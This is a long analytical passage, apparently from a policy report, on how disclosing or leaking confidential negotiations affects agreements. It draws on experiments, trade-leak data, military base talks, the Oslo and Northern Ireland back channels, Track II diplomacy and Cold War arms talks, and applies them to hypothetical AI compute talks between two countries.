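Publishing confidential talks often amounts to an accusation of inconsistency, for example that Tavia's leader praised limits in public and refused them in private. Audience-cost theory assumes that people punish leaders for such inconsistency. Stephen Chaudoin tested a related assumption in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), a survey experiment on trade. Chaudoin told some American respondents that a trade restriction would break an international agreement, and examined whether their reaction depended on their existing views on trade policy. People with firm opinions on either side reacted little to the broken promise, while those without firm opinions reacted more.

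If this holds beyond trade, an accusation of inconsistency should work best on a new subject, about which most people have not made up their minds. But ratifiers tend to have firm opinions. A Tavian general who wants very large AI models won't change position because Tavia's leader once told foreigners something different. The pressure would have to come from undecided voters, and in some countries voters have little influence on generals. Chaudoin, Myrick, and Juhl and Hilpert all surveyed people in democracies, so their results are weak evidence of how a disclosure would affect a government that does not face competitive elections.

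### Negotiators under observation

Disclosure also affects the negotiators, because after one disclosure they have reason to expect another. Psychologists have studied observed negotiators in the laboratory since the 1970s, usually with students who bargain over several items at once. Suppose one student values the first item at 8 points and the second at 2, and the other student's values are the reverse. If they split each item evenly, each gets 5 points. If each gives up the item they value less, each gets 8. To make that trade, they have to reveal something about their priorities and concede one item, which can look like weakness to an observer.

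In these experiments, some of the students must answer to a constituent for the result. In 1981, Peter Carnevale, Dean Pruitt and Scott Seilheimer reported that accountable negotiators reached worse joint results when they could see each other. A screen between them removed the effect, apparently because they could no longer try to stare each other down. Orly Ben-Yoav and Pruitt found in 1984 that accountability reduced joint gains when negotiators expected no further dealings, but increased them when they expected to cooperate afterwards. The later finding is encouraging for governments that will have to work together for years, but publishing what the other side said in confidence can quickly destroy the expectation of cooperation.

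Students bargaining for small sums may not behave like diplomats, but there is also evidence from the Federal Reserve's Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Since 1993 its members have known that the Fed will eventually publish transcripts of their meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, whose work Juhl and Hilpert review, found that members voiced less dissent after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later used software to analyse the transcripts. They too found signs of conformity, but they also found that members were more disciplined in their contributions, and this effect seemed to be larger.

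Publishing positions may also do less harm than publishing discussions. Sara Hagemann and Fabio Franchino argue that published voting records make bargaining in the EU's Council of Ministers more efficient because they clarify where each government stands. Norland could get some of this benefit by publishing the two sides' formal positions but not who suggested which compromise. Delegates could then keep exploring trades without having to defend each suggestion at home.

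Elected politicians recognise the danger of being watched. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council surveyed people at a 2017 conference of American state legislatures. One attendee said that compromise can be hard when legislators stick to talking points, which voters understand, and avoid more complicated deals. The trade between the two students would be complicated in this sense, since each gives up an entire item.

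### Leaks from trade negotiations

Leaks provide evidence from real talks, though not about openly authorised disclosures. Trade leaks are convenient to count because governments negotiate similar agreements repeatedly. Castle and Pelc compiled a dataset of 120 separate leaks of negotiating documents between 2006 and 2015, and found that leaks became more common over the period.

Castle and Pelc mainly asked whether most leaks are offensive or defensive. Leakers seldom explain themselves, so the answer depends heavily on circumstantial evidence. Leaks clustered around new legal provisions, and Castle and Pelc conclude that they were mostly defensive, serving people who wanted to limit the commitments. Such people would plausibly focus on new provisions. A familiar clause already appears in dozens of treaties, so its opponents gain little by leaking another draft, but opponents of a new clause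 may be able to stop it before it becomes standard.

The EU appears to have been the source of most leaks worldwide. This may be partly because many people there handle a negotiating text, since the European Commission has to keep both the member governments and the European Parliament informed. Castle and Pelc also used party manifestos to track the average EU party's views on economic liberalisation (freer markets and trade), and found that leaks were more common when the average party was more opposed to it. This would be surprising if leaks mainly came from people who wanted deeper trade agreements. But the evidence is only a correlation over ten years in which leaks were rising anyway, and it doesn't show who leaked a particular document or why.

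Castle and Pelc then examined a leak from the talks between Canada and the EU, using trade officials' internal communications and media coverage. Officials later released the same text themselves. The leak attracted more negative coverage than the official release, so the content alone can't explain the difference.

Several things could explain the difference between the two publications. A leaker can choose a sympathetic journalist and point to the most alarming clause, while officials bound by confidentiality struggle to reply. Readers may assume that a secret document is especially revealing, as the experiments by Travers and colleagues suggest, or rate it lower because it is secret, as Juhl and Hilpert's respondents did. Timing may also have mattered, because the text was no longer new the second time it appeared. One comparison can't separate these explanations, and a leak from another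 negotiation might have gone differently.

A government that wants a deal therefore has a fairly strong reason not to leak a draft, even one it thinks will look reasonable. An official release, preferably a joint one, should get a better reception. A government or faction that wants to weaken the deal has a reason to leak. If a Tavian official sees a leaked clause in a Norland newspaper and knows nothing else about it, the trade record suggests the leaker probably wanted a weaker agreement or none.

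But the record may understate how often people use disclosure to push for a more ambitious deal. A government that wants one can publish its offer and take credit for it. Officials who want to stop a deal their own government supports often can't publish openly, so they leak. Leak counts therefore include a larger share of opponents' disclosures than of supporters'. Trade deals also have well-organised opponents, such as industries that would face new competition. Opponents of an arms agreement may hold security clearances and have better ways to block it than leaking to the press.

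Castle and Pelc showed that leaks can shift public debate, but this doesn't necessarily change the final agreement. Canada and the EU signed their trade agreement in 2016 despite the leak and the protests.

### Military bases negotiated in public and in secret

Testing whether publicity affects the chance of an agreement requires records of many negotiations, including those that failed. For *The sound of silence*, Jonathan Brown compiled records of 218 rounds of talks about American military bases abroad, largely from declassified archives. The talks took place between 1939 and 1971 and produced 59 agreements. For each round, Brown noted whether the host government had publicly acknowledged an earlier round, whether each side made a concession, and whether the two sides signed an agreement. A government acknowledged a round if it admitted that the talks were taking place, even if it didn't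 reveal what was in them. A side made a concession if it accepted one of the other side's proposals or dropped one of its own.

The table gives Brown's estimates for a typical round.

| Outcome of the round | Host had not acknowledged earlier talks | Host had acknowledged earlier talks |
|---|---|---|
| The United States made a concession | 51.2% | 70.5% |
| The host made a concession | 89.1% | 72.8% |
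| The two sides signed an agreement | 17.5% | 8.2% |

After a host government went public, the United States made more concessions, as the host would hope. But the host also became less flexible, and the chance of an agreement in each round fell by about half. If the chance stayed the same from round to round, the two governments would have a 62 per cent chance of an agreement after five rounds when the host stayed silent and a 35 per cent chance when it went public.

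Brown attributes this pattern to third countries rather than to voters. When a small country admitted that it was discussing an American base, the Soviet Union and others could protest. The host could then ask the United States for more, on the grounds that hosting the base had become more difficult. The protests also made it harder for the host to accept less than it had demanded.

Denmark and Norway both publicly ruled out foreign bases in 1949, and both discussed bases with the United States between 1951 and 1953. Denmark publicised its talks. The Soviet Union responded with propaganda and diplomatic protests, and Sweden and Finland pressed Denmark to refuse because they feared Soviet countermeasures that might affect them too. The United States was more willing to make concessions to Denmark than to Norway, but Denmark adopted a position that the Americans could not accept, and the talks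 broke down. Danish domestic politics does not seem to explain this, since the governing Social Democrats faced no obvious pressure from their party, parliament or voters to refuse. Norway kept its talks secret and reached an agreement on military cooperation that its defence ministry considered very important.

Brown compared these two countries because they were alike in nearly every respect except whether they publicised the talks. But both cases fit the theory, so the comparison better explains how publicity could cause deadlock than it shows how often this happens. The statistics have weaknesses too. A host government might go public because the talks are already going badly, or because it doesn't much want a base. Brown reduces this problem by counting only acknowledgements of earlier rounds and adjusting for previous stalemates, but can't remove it. The estimate for agreements is also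 imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be much larger than a halving or close to zero.

The data also allow some comparison between leaks and official disclosure. Brown recorded whether newspapers in either country had reported on a possible base in the three months before a round. After such reports, hosts were less likely to make concessions (74 per cent, compared with 89 per cent), but the chance of an agreement did not clearly change. Perhaps official acknowledgement does more damage because a government can deny a newspaper story but not its own announcement. This estimate is also rough, and the reports include press speculation that did not come from a leak.

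After a newspaper story appeared, governments often ended up making an official announcement too. Press reports raised the estimated chance that the United States would go public from 51 to 95 per cent, and the chance that the host would do so from 34 to 88 per cent. A quiet leak is therefore likely to lead to an official statement, and perhaps to the other government's version of events.

Negotiations over military bases resemble arms control more than trade talks do, because they concern security and outside powers watch them closely. But the United States was often asking a much weaker country for land and access, and in the clearest case the main objections came from an adversary of both countries. In arms control, the adversaries negotiate with each other. If Norland and Tavia are rivals of similar strength, a third country's protest will probably matter less to them, and their suspicion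 of each other will matter more.

### Secret contacts with rebel groups

*Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations* (Kaya Uyar, 2025) compiles data on secret meetings, letters, phone calls and other contacts between democratic governments and 56 rebel groups from 1970 to 2015. Rebel groups carried out an estimated 17.6 per cent fewer terrorist attacks in years when the government sent someone important, such as a prime minister, a minister or a military officer. The reduction was 22.5 per cent after adjusting for other influences, including foreign support for the rebels and the presence of a mediator.

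Kaya Uyar's explanation is that a leak would hurt the government more if a minister was in the room. A government can claim that a junior messenger acted without permission, but it can hardly say this about a minister. The rebels know this, so they take the minister's presence as a sign that the government is serious. If this is right, the risk of exposure can make secret talks more convincing, provided neither side exposes them. A government that habitually publishes its own secret talks would then become harder to believe, since it evidently does not mind exposure.

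The study compares senior envoys with junior ones, not secret talks with public ones. Governments may also send ministers when they already expect violence to fall, and adjusting for the previous year's attacks only partly corrects for this. *Talks before the talks* (Doyle and Hegele, 2021) provides another dataset, which covers efforts between 2005 and 2015 to bring the sides of civil conflicts together before formal negotiations. Kaya Uyar objects that it leaves out secret talks held after official negotiations have begun, when they might help break a deadlock. Kaya Uyar also doubts the dataset's reliability because it relies on a yearbook with unclear sources.

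Neither dataset can show what would have happened if a government had announced its secret talks earlier or not at all. But some secret talks have continued after a government announced them. In February 2012, Colombia's government began secret talks in Cuba with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group it had been fighting for decades. It announced the talks that August, before formal negotiations began in Havana. The negotiators announced a final agreement four years later.

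## What studies of back channels and Track II show

Researchers have learned more about what secrecy allows negotiators to do from individual peace processes than from statistics, by interviewing participants and reading their private papers. They know the Israeli-Palestinian and Northern Ireland conflicts especially well. In both, secret talks became public in 1993. By then the Israelis and Palestinians had a finished text, while the British government had only a stalled exchange of messages.

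### How secret talks get past a deadlock

Wanis-St. John spent eight years researching negotiations between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), then the Palestinians' leadership in exile, and concluded that leaders use back channels to cope with uncertainty. They may be unsure what they would lose just by starting to talk, because a government that denies an enemy's right to exist makes a concession by meeting it publicly. They are also unsure what spoilers, people who want the talks to fail, would do if they found out.

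Leaders also don't know what the other side would accept. A back channel helps them find out because they usually give the job to someone they trust, who can depart from official policy. Wanis-St. John found that every Israeli and Palestinian back-channel negotiator from 1993 to 2000 was closer to the leader and had more freedom than the front-channel diplomats. Because any talks may fail, a leader with an election coming may also prefer talks that can fail unnoticed.

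Disclosure brings back most of this uncertainty. The negotiators still know what they learned about each other's priorities, but their leaders again have to worry about spoilers and the embarrassment of failure.

Negotiators also talk differently in private. In *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, Pruitt (2008) retells a NASA official's story about stalled contract talks. The company's negotiator invited his government counterpart out for coffee. They went to the counterpart's office instead, agreed to settle somewhere in the middle, and found a figure that the company's negotiator thought he could persuade his colleagues to accept.

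Pruitt argues that in a full meeting, almost any concession hurts some group on the negotiator's own side, and a team member from that group will object. Two people alone can more easily decide which demands matter most and trade away the others. Jan Egeland, a Norwegian minister who helped host secret Israeli–Palestinian talks near Oslo in 1993, estimated that the negotiators spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours in real negotiation. He thought the two sides in the official Washington talks spent almost all their time blaming each other. Egeland was not a neutral judge, but the Washington talks had produced no agreement in two years.

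Enemies who can't meet at all may communicate through intermediaries. Gerry Adams led Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. Before formal peace talks began there in 1997, Adams talked to John Hume, the leader of a moderate Irish nationalist party. Hume talked to Irish officials, who talked to British officials. The public knew about some of these conversations, but not that they were being used to pass messages between Adams and British officials. Hume and the Irish officials kept helping after Adams and the British began negotiating directly.

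Messages can change as they pass from person to person, so leaders need another way to check them. During the Oslo talks, Israel asked Egypt's president to find out whether the PLO's negotiator was expressing the views of its chairman, Yasser Arafat.

### Who proposes talks first

Sometimes the deadlock is over whether to talk at all. *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2018) models two enemies who would both gain from talks. In each round, each side either proposes talks or waits. If both propose, each gets 8 points. If only one proposes, it gets 6, because it looks desperate, and the other gets 10. If both wait, each loses a point, which represents the danger of an accidental attack, and they play again for points worth 10 per cent less.

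Let *w* be the probability that a side waits and *V* the value of playing the game. If each side is as well off proposing as waiting, then

*V* = 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = *w*(−1 + 0.9*V*) + 10(1 − *w*).

In the solution, each side waits two-thirds of the time and can expect 6.67 points. There is a 56 per cent chance that at least one side proposes talks in any given round.

A back channel lets each side find out whether the other is willing before it proposes anything publicly, so going first is less humiliating. Suppose this halves the penalty for going first, so that a side that proposes alone gets 7 points and the other gets 9. By the same calculation, each side waits only 45 per cent of the time, and the chance of a proposal rises to 79 per cent.

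Publicity could make a proposal more or less likely. Mukharji and Zeckhauser point out that both sides become more willing to make a proposal when waiting does more harm, so a disclosure that made the public angry about the delay might help. But it would probably also make going first more embarrassing. If it doubled both the harm from waiting and the penalty for proposing alone, the chance of a proposal would fall from 56 to 46 per cent.

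These numbers are illustrative, and the equilibrium is unstable. If one side becomes slightly more likely to wait, the other does best to propose at once. The model also assumes that both sides want talks. But a government can use a back channel to gain time, as Mukharji and Zeckhauser suspect North Korea might have done in 2017 while it improved its missiles.

### The Oslo channel

Israel began official talks with Palestinians in 1991 but refused to let the PLO take part. The prime minister then, Yitzhak Shamir, later admitted that he had planned to draw out the talks while expanding Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In January 1993, under a new government, two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials secretly in Norway. Because the academics held no office, Israel could still deny that it was negotiating with the PLO. The negotiator Joel Singer recalled in Fathom (2018) that when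 ministers brought him in that May, he reviewed a draft the academics and the PLO had written. Israel then sent officials to take over.

Secrecy protected the Oslo talks from events that stopped the official ones. In December 1992 Israel deported 415 activists of Hamas, an Islamist group that opposed the peace process. The Palestinian delegation walked out of the official talks in Washington and stayed away until April, but the Oslo meetings began in January and continued without interruption.

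Secrecy also allowed a manoeuvre that would have failed in public. Wanis-St. John describes in *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy* how Shimon Peres, Israel's foreign minister, wanted to offer the PLO self-rule in Gaza and part of the West Bank. Peres thought the PLO would see little value in an Israeli proposal, so he asked Egypt to persuade the PLO to demand this, then pretended to be reluctant to agree. If a newspaper had reported his request, the PLO would have learned that the concession it had worked to win was Israel's own idea.

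The two sides kept the talks secret until they had a text. Negotiators initialled it in late August, and according to *The Oslo Accord*, Arafat and Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, signed letters recognising each other on 9 and 10 September. The two sides signed the agreement publicly on 13 September. Opponents had a few weeks, instead of eight months, to mobilise against it before the ceremony.

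Opponents of the Oslo accord had much longer to mobilise against its implementation than they had before it was signed. The accord postponed the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders, and left even the first Israeli withdrawals for later talks. Israel State Archives' *From declaration to reality* records Rabin complaining to Arafat on 6 October 1993 that weeks had passed since the signing and nothing had happened. Israel and the PLO did not settle the terms for Gaza and the town of Jericho until May 1994. According to a Palestinian negotiator, the Israeli army took a harder line in those talks because Israel had kept it out of the Oslo channel.

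Israel and the PLO soon returned to secrecy. They reached six major agreements between the Oslo signing and September 1995, and used back channels as well as front channels for five of them. One secret team moved between cities and hotels for nine months to avoid the press. Uri Savir, who led the Israeli side, later said that this reliance on secrecy had detached the negotiators from public opinion. The secrecy also caused resentment among the Palestinian negotiators. Saeb Erekat, who worked in both kinds of channel, complained about what Wanis-St. John calls "channel shopping". If Israelis disliked his answer in the front channel, he said, they would go to one of his colleagues in the back channel for a better one.

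Opposition grew on both sides. Hamas carried out suicide bombings, Israeli settlers attacked Palestinians, and in November 1995 an Israeli who opposed the peace process assassinated Rabin. The government elected the following year delayed and renegotiated withdrawals its predecessor had promised.

Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels help negotiators reach an early breakthrough but do more harm the longer leaders depend on them. Excluded groups learn to expect secret deals and prepare to resist them, which gives leaders another reason for secrecy. This is plausible, but secrecy was only one of several reasons the Oslo process failed, as Wanis-St. John acknowledges. Violence and the growth of settlements might have destroyed an openly negotiated agreement too. Pruitt thinks that including more Palestinians at Oslo would have produced a more durable deal, but concedes that it might have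 prevented any deal.

### Northern Ireland in 1993

Brendan Duddy, a businessman from Derry, carried messages between a British intelligence officer and the leaders of Sinn Féin and the IRA, although British ministers had long insisted that they would not talk to the IRA. The political scientist Niall Ó Dochartaigh, writing in The Conversation, says that the IRA offered a ceasefire through this back channel in early 1993. Britain did not agree to talks, and after some recrimination the two sides largely stopped using the channel.

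On 28 November the *Observer* published a British document from the exchange, which had come through Willie McCrea, a member of parliament from a hard-line party that wanted Northern Ireland to remain British. In *Analysis of British Government/IRA Documentation* (1993), officials in the Department of the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister's office, thought that someone on the British side had probably leaked it, possibly someone in the police or the security service. If so, the leaker presumably wanted to stop the contacts.

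Sir Patrick Mayhew, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, had denied on television less than two weeks earlier that anyone had been in touch with Sinn Féin or the IRA on the government's behalf. On 29 November he gave Parliament what he said were all the messages. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he said the exchange had begun in February with a message from Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin that "the conflict is over". McGuinness called the message a fake. Sinn Féin released its own versions of some documents the same day, and in January published *Setting the record straight* (1994), in which it accused the government of forgery and dated the contacts from 1990.

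Outsiders could check only some of this. In Sinn Féin's version of a message from March, Britain offered "progressive entry into dialogue" if violence ended, while in Britain's version it offered only dialogue. Republicans had asked what that phrase meant in a reply that Britain itself published, and Irish officials took this as evidence that Sinn Féin's version was authentic. Mayhew soon corrected what he called transcription and typing errors, and said they did not change the sense of the messages. His predecessor, Peter Brooke, later revealed contacts before 1993, which supported Sinn Féin on that point.

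The documents did not settle who had written the February message, and neither side may have been lying. The Irish Times' *Fake it till you make it* describes how Duddy, the intermediary, tried to draw the two sides' positions closer together, which can change a message. A government that publishes its file on secret talks should therefore expect the other side to publish a different one. If Norland released its record of the compute talks, Tavia could dispute the most important sentence, and readers would need both sets of documents to judge between the two accounts.

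The leak nevertheless did much less damage than ministers had feared. The Los Angeles Times' *Disclosure of Secret IRA Contacts Embarrasses Major, Perils Accord* reported immediate calls for Mayhew and the prime minister, John Major, to resign. But the opposition Labour Party supported the contacts and said it would seek no party advantage. The Speaker ordered Ian Paisley, the leader of McCrea's party, out of the chamber for accusing Mayhew of lying. Paisley told Mayhew that people in Northern Ireland were angry about the government's denials, not the existence of a channel. John Chilcot, a senior British official, later recalled fearing that Parliament would demand Mayhew's resignation, and then feeling immense relief.

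Within weeks, the British and Irish governments issued the Downing Street Declaration, in which Britain acknowledged a right to Irish self-determination, subject to the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, broke it in 1996, and renewed it in 1997. The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998.

Ó Dochartaigh argues that the exposure accelerated this process by breaking the taboo on contact and revealing how much support a settlement had. Ministers had expected Parliament to be much more hostile than it was. This resembles the best theoretical case for disclosure, in which a leader wrongly believes that ratifiers would reject a deal.

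But the effect may have been modest. The British and Irish governments were already discussing a summit before the leak, and they based much of their declaration on a text that had emerged from the talks between Hume and Adams. The leak also came at a convenient time, because Duddy's channel was no longer achieving much and, as Pruitt notes, other channels survived. The British documents revealed no dramatic secret concession. Mayhew could say that they mostly repeated public policy, whereas Peres could not have said that about his message to Egypt if someone had exposed it.

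Neither side took the episode as a reason to negotiate in public. Adams said Sinn Féin still wanted to protect the line of contact. On 9 December Mayhew refused to tell Parliament whether any more messages had passed. His reason, according to Hansard, was that the channel could function only if both sides respected its secrecy.

Pruitt attributes the different outcomes in Northern Ireland and at Oslo mainly to how the negotiators used secrecy. In Northern Ireland, intermediaries spent nine years persuading most of the important groups, including armed ones, to join formal talks. The leaders who signed the agreement then campaigned for it in a referendum. The Oslo negotiators took ten months and left out many people who could later obstruct the deal. Pruitt therefore recommends using back channels to bring more groups into the talks, then completing the agreement in a front channel.

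### What Track II can contribute

Track II participants can draft proposals and test whether particular wording offends the other side. They also get to know people who may later become ministers or advise them. But participants can't commit a government, so officials who like an idea still have to negotiate it themselves.

China suspended direct military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the US National Security Council at the time, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about what resumed talks might cover and how senior the participants should be. They then negotiated over those ideas in the official channel. In 2023 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to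 restore the talks.

Track II was useful because it let the United States gauge China's interest without making an official request, which made it less risky to go first. A newspaper story that Washington was asking for talks would have removed much of this advantage. But Beran's account does not prove that Track II was necessary. The two governments might have restored the talks anyway, and Beran was about to become president of an organisation that runs Track II meetings. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in similar discussions about economics and AI, told the same reporter that these discussions can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot replace leadership from governments.

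### When unofficial talks become public

Exposure can badly hurt participants in unofficial talks, because they may have no government to defend them. Hume was a party leader, not an academic, but like a Track II participant he could not make commitments for the IRA or a government. In April 1993 someone saw him leaving a house in Derry with Adams. Critics condemned him for talking to terrorists, and loyalist paramilitaries cited his talks to justify killing Catholic civilians. The British and Irish governments also had contacts with republicans, but the public did not know about them, so only Hume was blamed. In Business Post's *John Hume* (2020), Ó Dochartaigh writes that the pressure almost made Hume give up.

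Most Track II participants face smaller risks, but they may lose the access and candor that make them useful. If a Norland newspaper named the retired Tavian general who suggested that Tavia could accept inspectors, the general might lose access to old colleagues in the ministry or face an investigation. Other participants close to power would probably leave the group first, since they have the most to lose, and those who stayed would speak more carefully. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who takes part in Track II talks on AI, told KPBS that people are more candid when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

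Publicity is safer if the participants choose it together. In 1985 white South African businessmen held a well-publicised meeting with exiled leaders of the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid. Pruitt says this friendly meeting seems to have improved each side's image of the other. The meeting would have achieved much less in secret, because the main news was that the two groups could talk.

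Hume and Adams published some of their work and withheld the rest. Two weeks after their talks were exposed, they issued a joint statement that the Irish people had a right to self-determination, and that the people of Ireland had to agree on how to exercise it. In September they announced that they would send a report to the Irish government, but did not disclose its details. This let them show that they agreed on a principle while leaving governments free to change the wording. The governments seem to have needed that freedom. Adams complained in October that both prime ministers had rejected the initiative, yet the prime ministers' declaration in December drew heavily on its text.

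An agreed statement is therefore most useful when every participant has approved the wording and the group wants to show that agreement is possible. It is less useful when officials might quietly adopt the group's proposal, because they may find it harder to accept one that the public associates with an enemy. The group would then do better to give its draft to both governments and let them take the credit.

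### The talks that historians miss

Historians rarely learn about secret channels that failed quietly. They can study the British–IRA channel in detail because Duddy kept diaries and other papers. *Together in the middle* (Ó Dochartaigh, 2011) draws on these and other sources. The Israel State Archives published documents on the Oslo talks from the private collection of Yair Hirschfeld, one of the two academics, but the collection does not cover high-level talks in which Rabin took part. The number of Oslo meetings is also uncertain, as Pruitt counts 12 and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported 18.

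Participants in a successful back channel also have more reason to talk about it afterwards. Some failures come to light, such as the secret contacts between Egypt and the United States before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, whose failure helped convince Egypt's president to fight. But most failed channels don't end in war, so historians have less reason to study them.

Historians are more likely to learn about secret back channels that succeeded than about those that failed. This makes back channels look more successful than they are, and could also make exposure look more harmful than it is. Suppose governments keep 20 back channels secret while they are operating. Five lead to agreements, which the governments announce, and 15 fail, and historians later discover only three of those. Newspapers expose another 20 channels, of which five also lead to agreements. A quarter of the channels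 succeed in each group, so exposure has made no difference. But historians know about all 20 exposed channels and only eight of the others, so they would calculate a success rate of 25 per cent with exposure and 63 per cent without it.

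## Disclosure in Cold War negotiations

The United States has declassified many of the memos, cables and tapes in which its Cold War officials discussed what to make public. These records show fairly clearly what American leaders hoped to gain from a disclosure. Soviet and North Vietnamese records are less complete, so it is harder to tell whether a disclosure changed anyone's mind in Moscow or Hanoi.

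### Nixon reveals the Vietnam talks

Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, began meeting North Vietnamese negotiators secretly in Paris in August 1969. By 1971 the main obstacle was Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, whom North Vietnam wanted the United States to help remove. Nixon refused. In October the Americans sent a new proposal. The two sides planned to meet on 20 November, but the senior North Vietnamese negotiator, Le Duc Tho, fell ill, and the Americans would not meet his colleague Xuan Thuy alone. By January 1972 North Vietnam had still not replied to the proposal.

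Meanwhile, secrecy was hurting Nixon at home. The communist side had published a seven-point peace plan and was challenging the United States to answer it. Kissinger had already answered a similar nine-point plan in private, but Nixon couldn't say so without revealing the talks.

Nixon and Kissinger discussed when to reveal the secret Vietnam talks in a telephone call on 1 January 1972, which the University of Virginia Press has transcribed. They talked mostly about American politics. Nixon wanted to avoid days when presidential candidates were announcing their campaigns, and to speak before his State of the Union address so that Vietnam would not take up much of it. Kissinger preferred to wait until nearer Nixon's visit to China in February, because once the plan was public, critics could shape their own proposals in response. They also needed Thieu's consent. Nixon spoke on 25 January,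 five days after the State of the Union.

According to White House (1972) planning papers, the speech was meant to "unite Americans and hopefully engage the other side in genuine negotiations". The staff do not seem to have expected much progress on negotiations. They drafted a message telling South Korea's president that Washington was "under no illusions of early acceptance". They also prepared messages for allied governments, the Soviet Union and China, and listed people to telephone before the speech, including the evangelist Billy Graham.

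Nixon described Kissinger's meetings on television and published an eight-point plan. Under the plan, the United States would withdraw within six months of an agreement, and both sides would release their prisoners and cease fire. South Vietnam would hold a new presidential election, and Thieu would resign a month before it. Nixon argued that "public disclosure may help to break a secret deadlock" (Nixon Foundation, *A Public Plan for Peace*, 2016).

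Nixon still left the North Vietnamese an offer they could accept. The day after the speech, an American general delivered a note to their representative in Paris. In the note, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the United States to the Democratic Republic of Vietnam*, the United States stood by every private offer and proposed that Kissinger return to Paris. The representative replied that the speech had broken the two sides' understanding about confidentiality.

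The published plan also differed slightly from the private one. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that it was vaguer about withdrawal than the October proposal. The planning papers give this some support. In a cable two days before the speech, Kissinger changed the wording so that nobody could present 1 September 1972 as a fixed date for withdrawal.

North Vietnam's radio quickly dismissed the plan as an attempt to quiet Nixon's critics before the election. According to *Foreign Radio and Press Reaction to President Nixon's 25 January TV Address* (1972), a report by the US government's broadcast-monitoring service, FBIS, that first commentary ignored the secret talks. Hanoi did not release its own account of why the talks had broken down until 31 January.

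The negotiators did not meet privately again until 2 May, after North Vietnam had launched a full-scale invasion of the South on 30 March. The speech is very unlikely to have caused the invasion. Nixon and his secretary of state were already discussing whether to bomb forces preparing a massive offensive on the night of the speech, according to the University of Virginia Press's transcript, *Richard M. Nixon, Henry A. Kissinger, and William P. Rogers*.

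According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Xuan Thuy began the May meeting by complaining about the disclosure. He asked whether the talks were supposed to be secret and said his side would accept either answer. Kissinger said that the substance should stay secret and that both sides should agree on any announcement. Le Duc Tho later said that it "won't do" to start from the eight points. According to a press report reproduced in The Battle of Kontum's *Kissinger Held Secret Talks In Paris* (1972), within three days North Vietnamese sources had revealed the meeting and the White House had confirmed it.

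Nixon's disclosure damaged the confidentiality of the talks but did not end them. After several friendlier meetings that summer, Kissinger and Le Duc Tho reached a draft agreement in October. North Vietnam dropped its demand that the United States remove Thieu, and the United States agreed to let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South.

Historians disagree about why Hanoi moved, but neither main explanation depends on the speech. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on these months credits American bombing, which it says convinced the communists that they could not win while the United States remained in the war. An article from History News Network argues that Hanoi moved mostly because it judged that the military balance would favour it once the Americans left and that Nixon was under political pressure to compromise. If that is right, a speech that relieved that pressure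 would have given Hanoi slightly less reason to expect concessions.

The speech probably worked better at home. Even the hostile critic in the New York Review of Books thought the Democrats had let themselves be trapped into commenting too soon.

North Vietnam then used the same tactic. Thieu rejected the October draft, and the Americans put off signing it. On 26 October Radio Hanoi broadcast a summary of the terms and an account of the negotiations. Time's *The Shape of Peace* compared the broadcast to Nixon's speech in January. In memoirs that Time later excerpted, Kissinger wrote that the North Vietnamese hoped to force Nixon's hand. On the day of the broadcast, Kissinger told reporters that peace was "at hand".

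Hanoi had a stronger case than Nixon had in January 1972, because it was publishing terms that Kissinger had already accepted. The broadcast still did not get the agreement signed. Carland and Keefer's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX, Vietnam* describes how Nixon sent Kissinger back in November to renegotiate 69 points on Thieu's behalf, and the North Vietnamese reopened points of their own. The United States bombed North Vietnam heavily in December, and the parties signed an agreement in January 1973 that differed little from the October draft.

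### A joint announcement and a leak in 1971

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and soon reached a deadlock over what to limit. The Soviets wanted an agreement on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Americans also wanted to limit offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

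Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, worked on a compromise through a back channel from January 1971. On 20 May the two governments announced it simultaneously. They would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The Soviets had dropped their demand for an agreement on ABM systems alone, and the Americans had put off a full treaty on offensive weapons.

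Neither government had to concede first in public. The announcement didn't reveal who had proposed what, and it made returning to its old position awkward for either government. The two governments signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. But private bargaining had ended the deadlock before the announcement, which can at most have held the two sides to the compromise.

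The way Kissinger reached the compromise also caused problems. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, learned of the back channel only shortly before the announcement. The text left open whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, and Kissinger had let Dobrynin think that the United States could accept either answer. American negotiators spent much of the next year trying to get those missiles included, and eventually succeeded.

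The talks also survived a leak. On 23 July 1971 the *New York Times* published an article by William Beecher on the American negotiating position, including a proposal to stop building new missiles. Nixon was furious, and White House officials believed the article had given away a fallback position, which is a serious loss in principle. The new White House leak unit, later known as the Plumbers, investigated. But the Soviets stayed in the talks, and the compromise announced in May remained in place.

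### Carter's deep cuts

In November 1974 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and President Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Their negotiators then failed to turn this into a treaty, mainly because they disagreed about American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber known as Backfire. Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted to go much further than the Vladivostok agreement.

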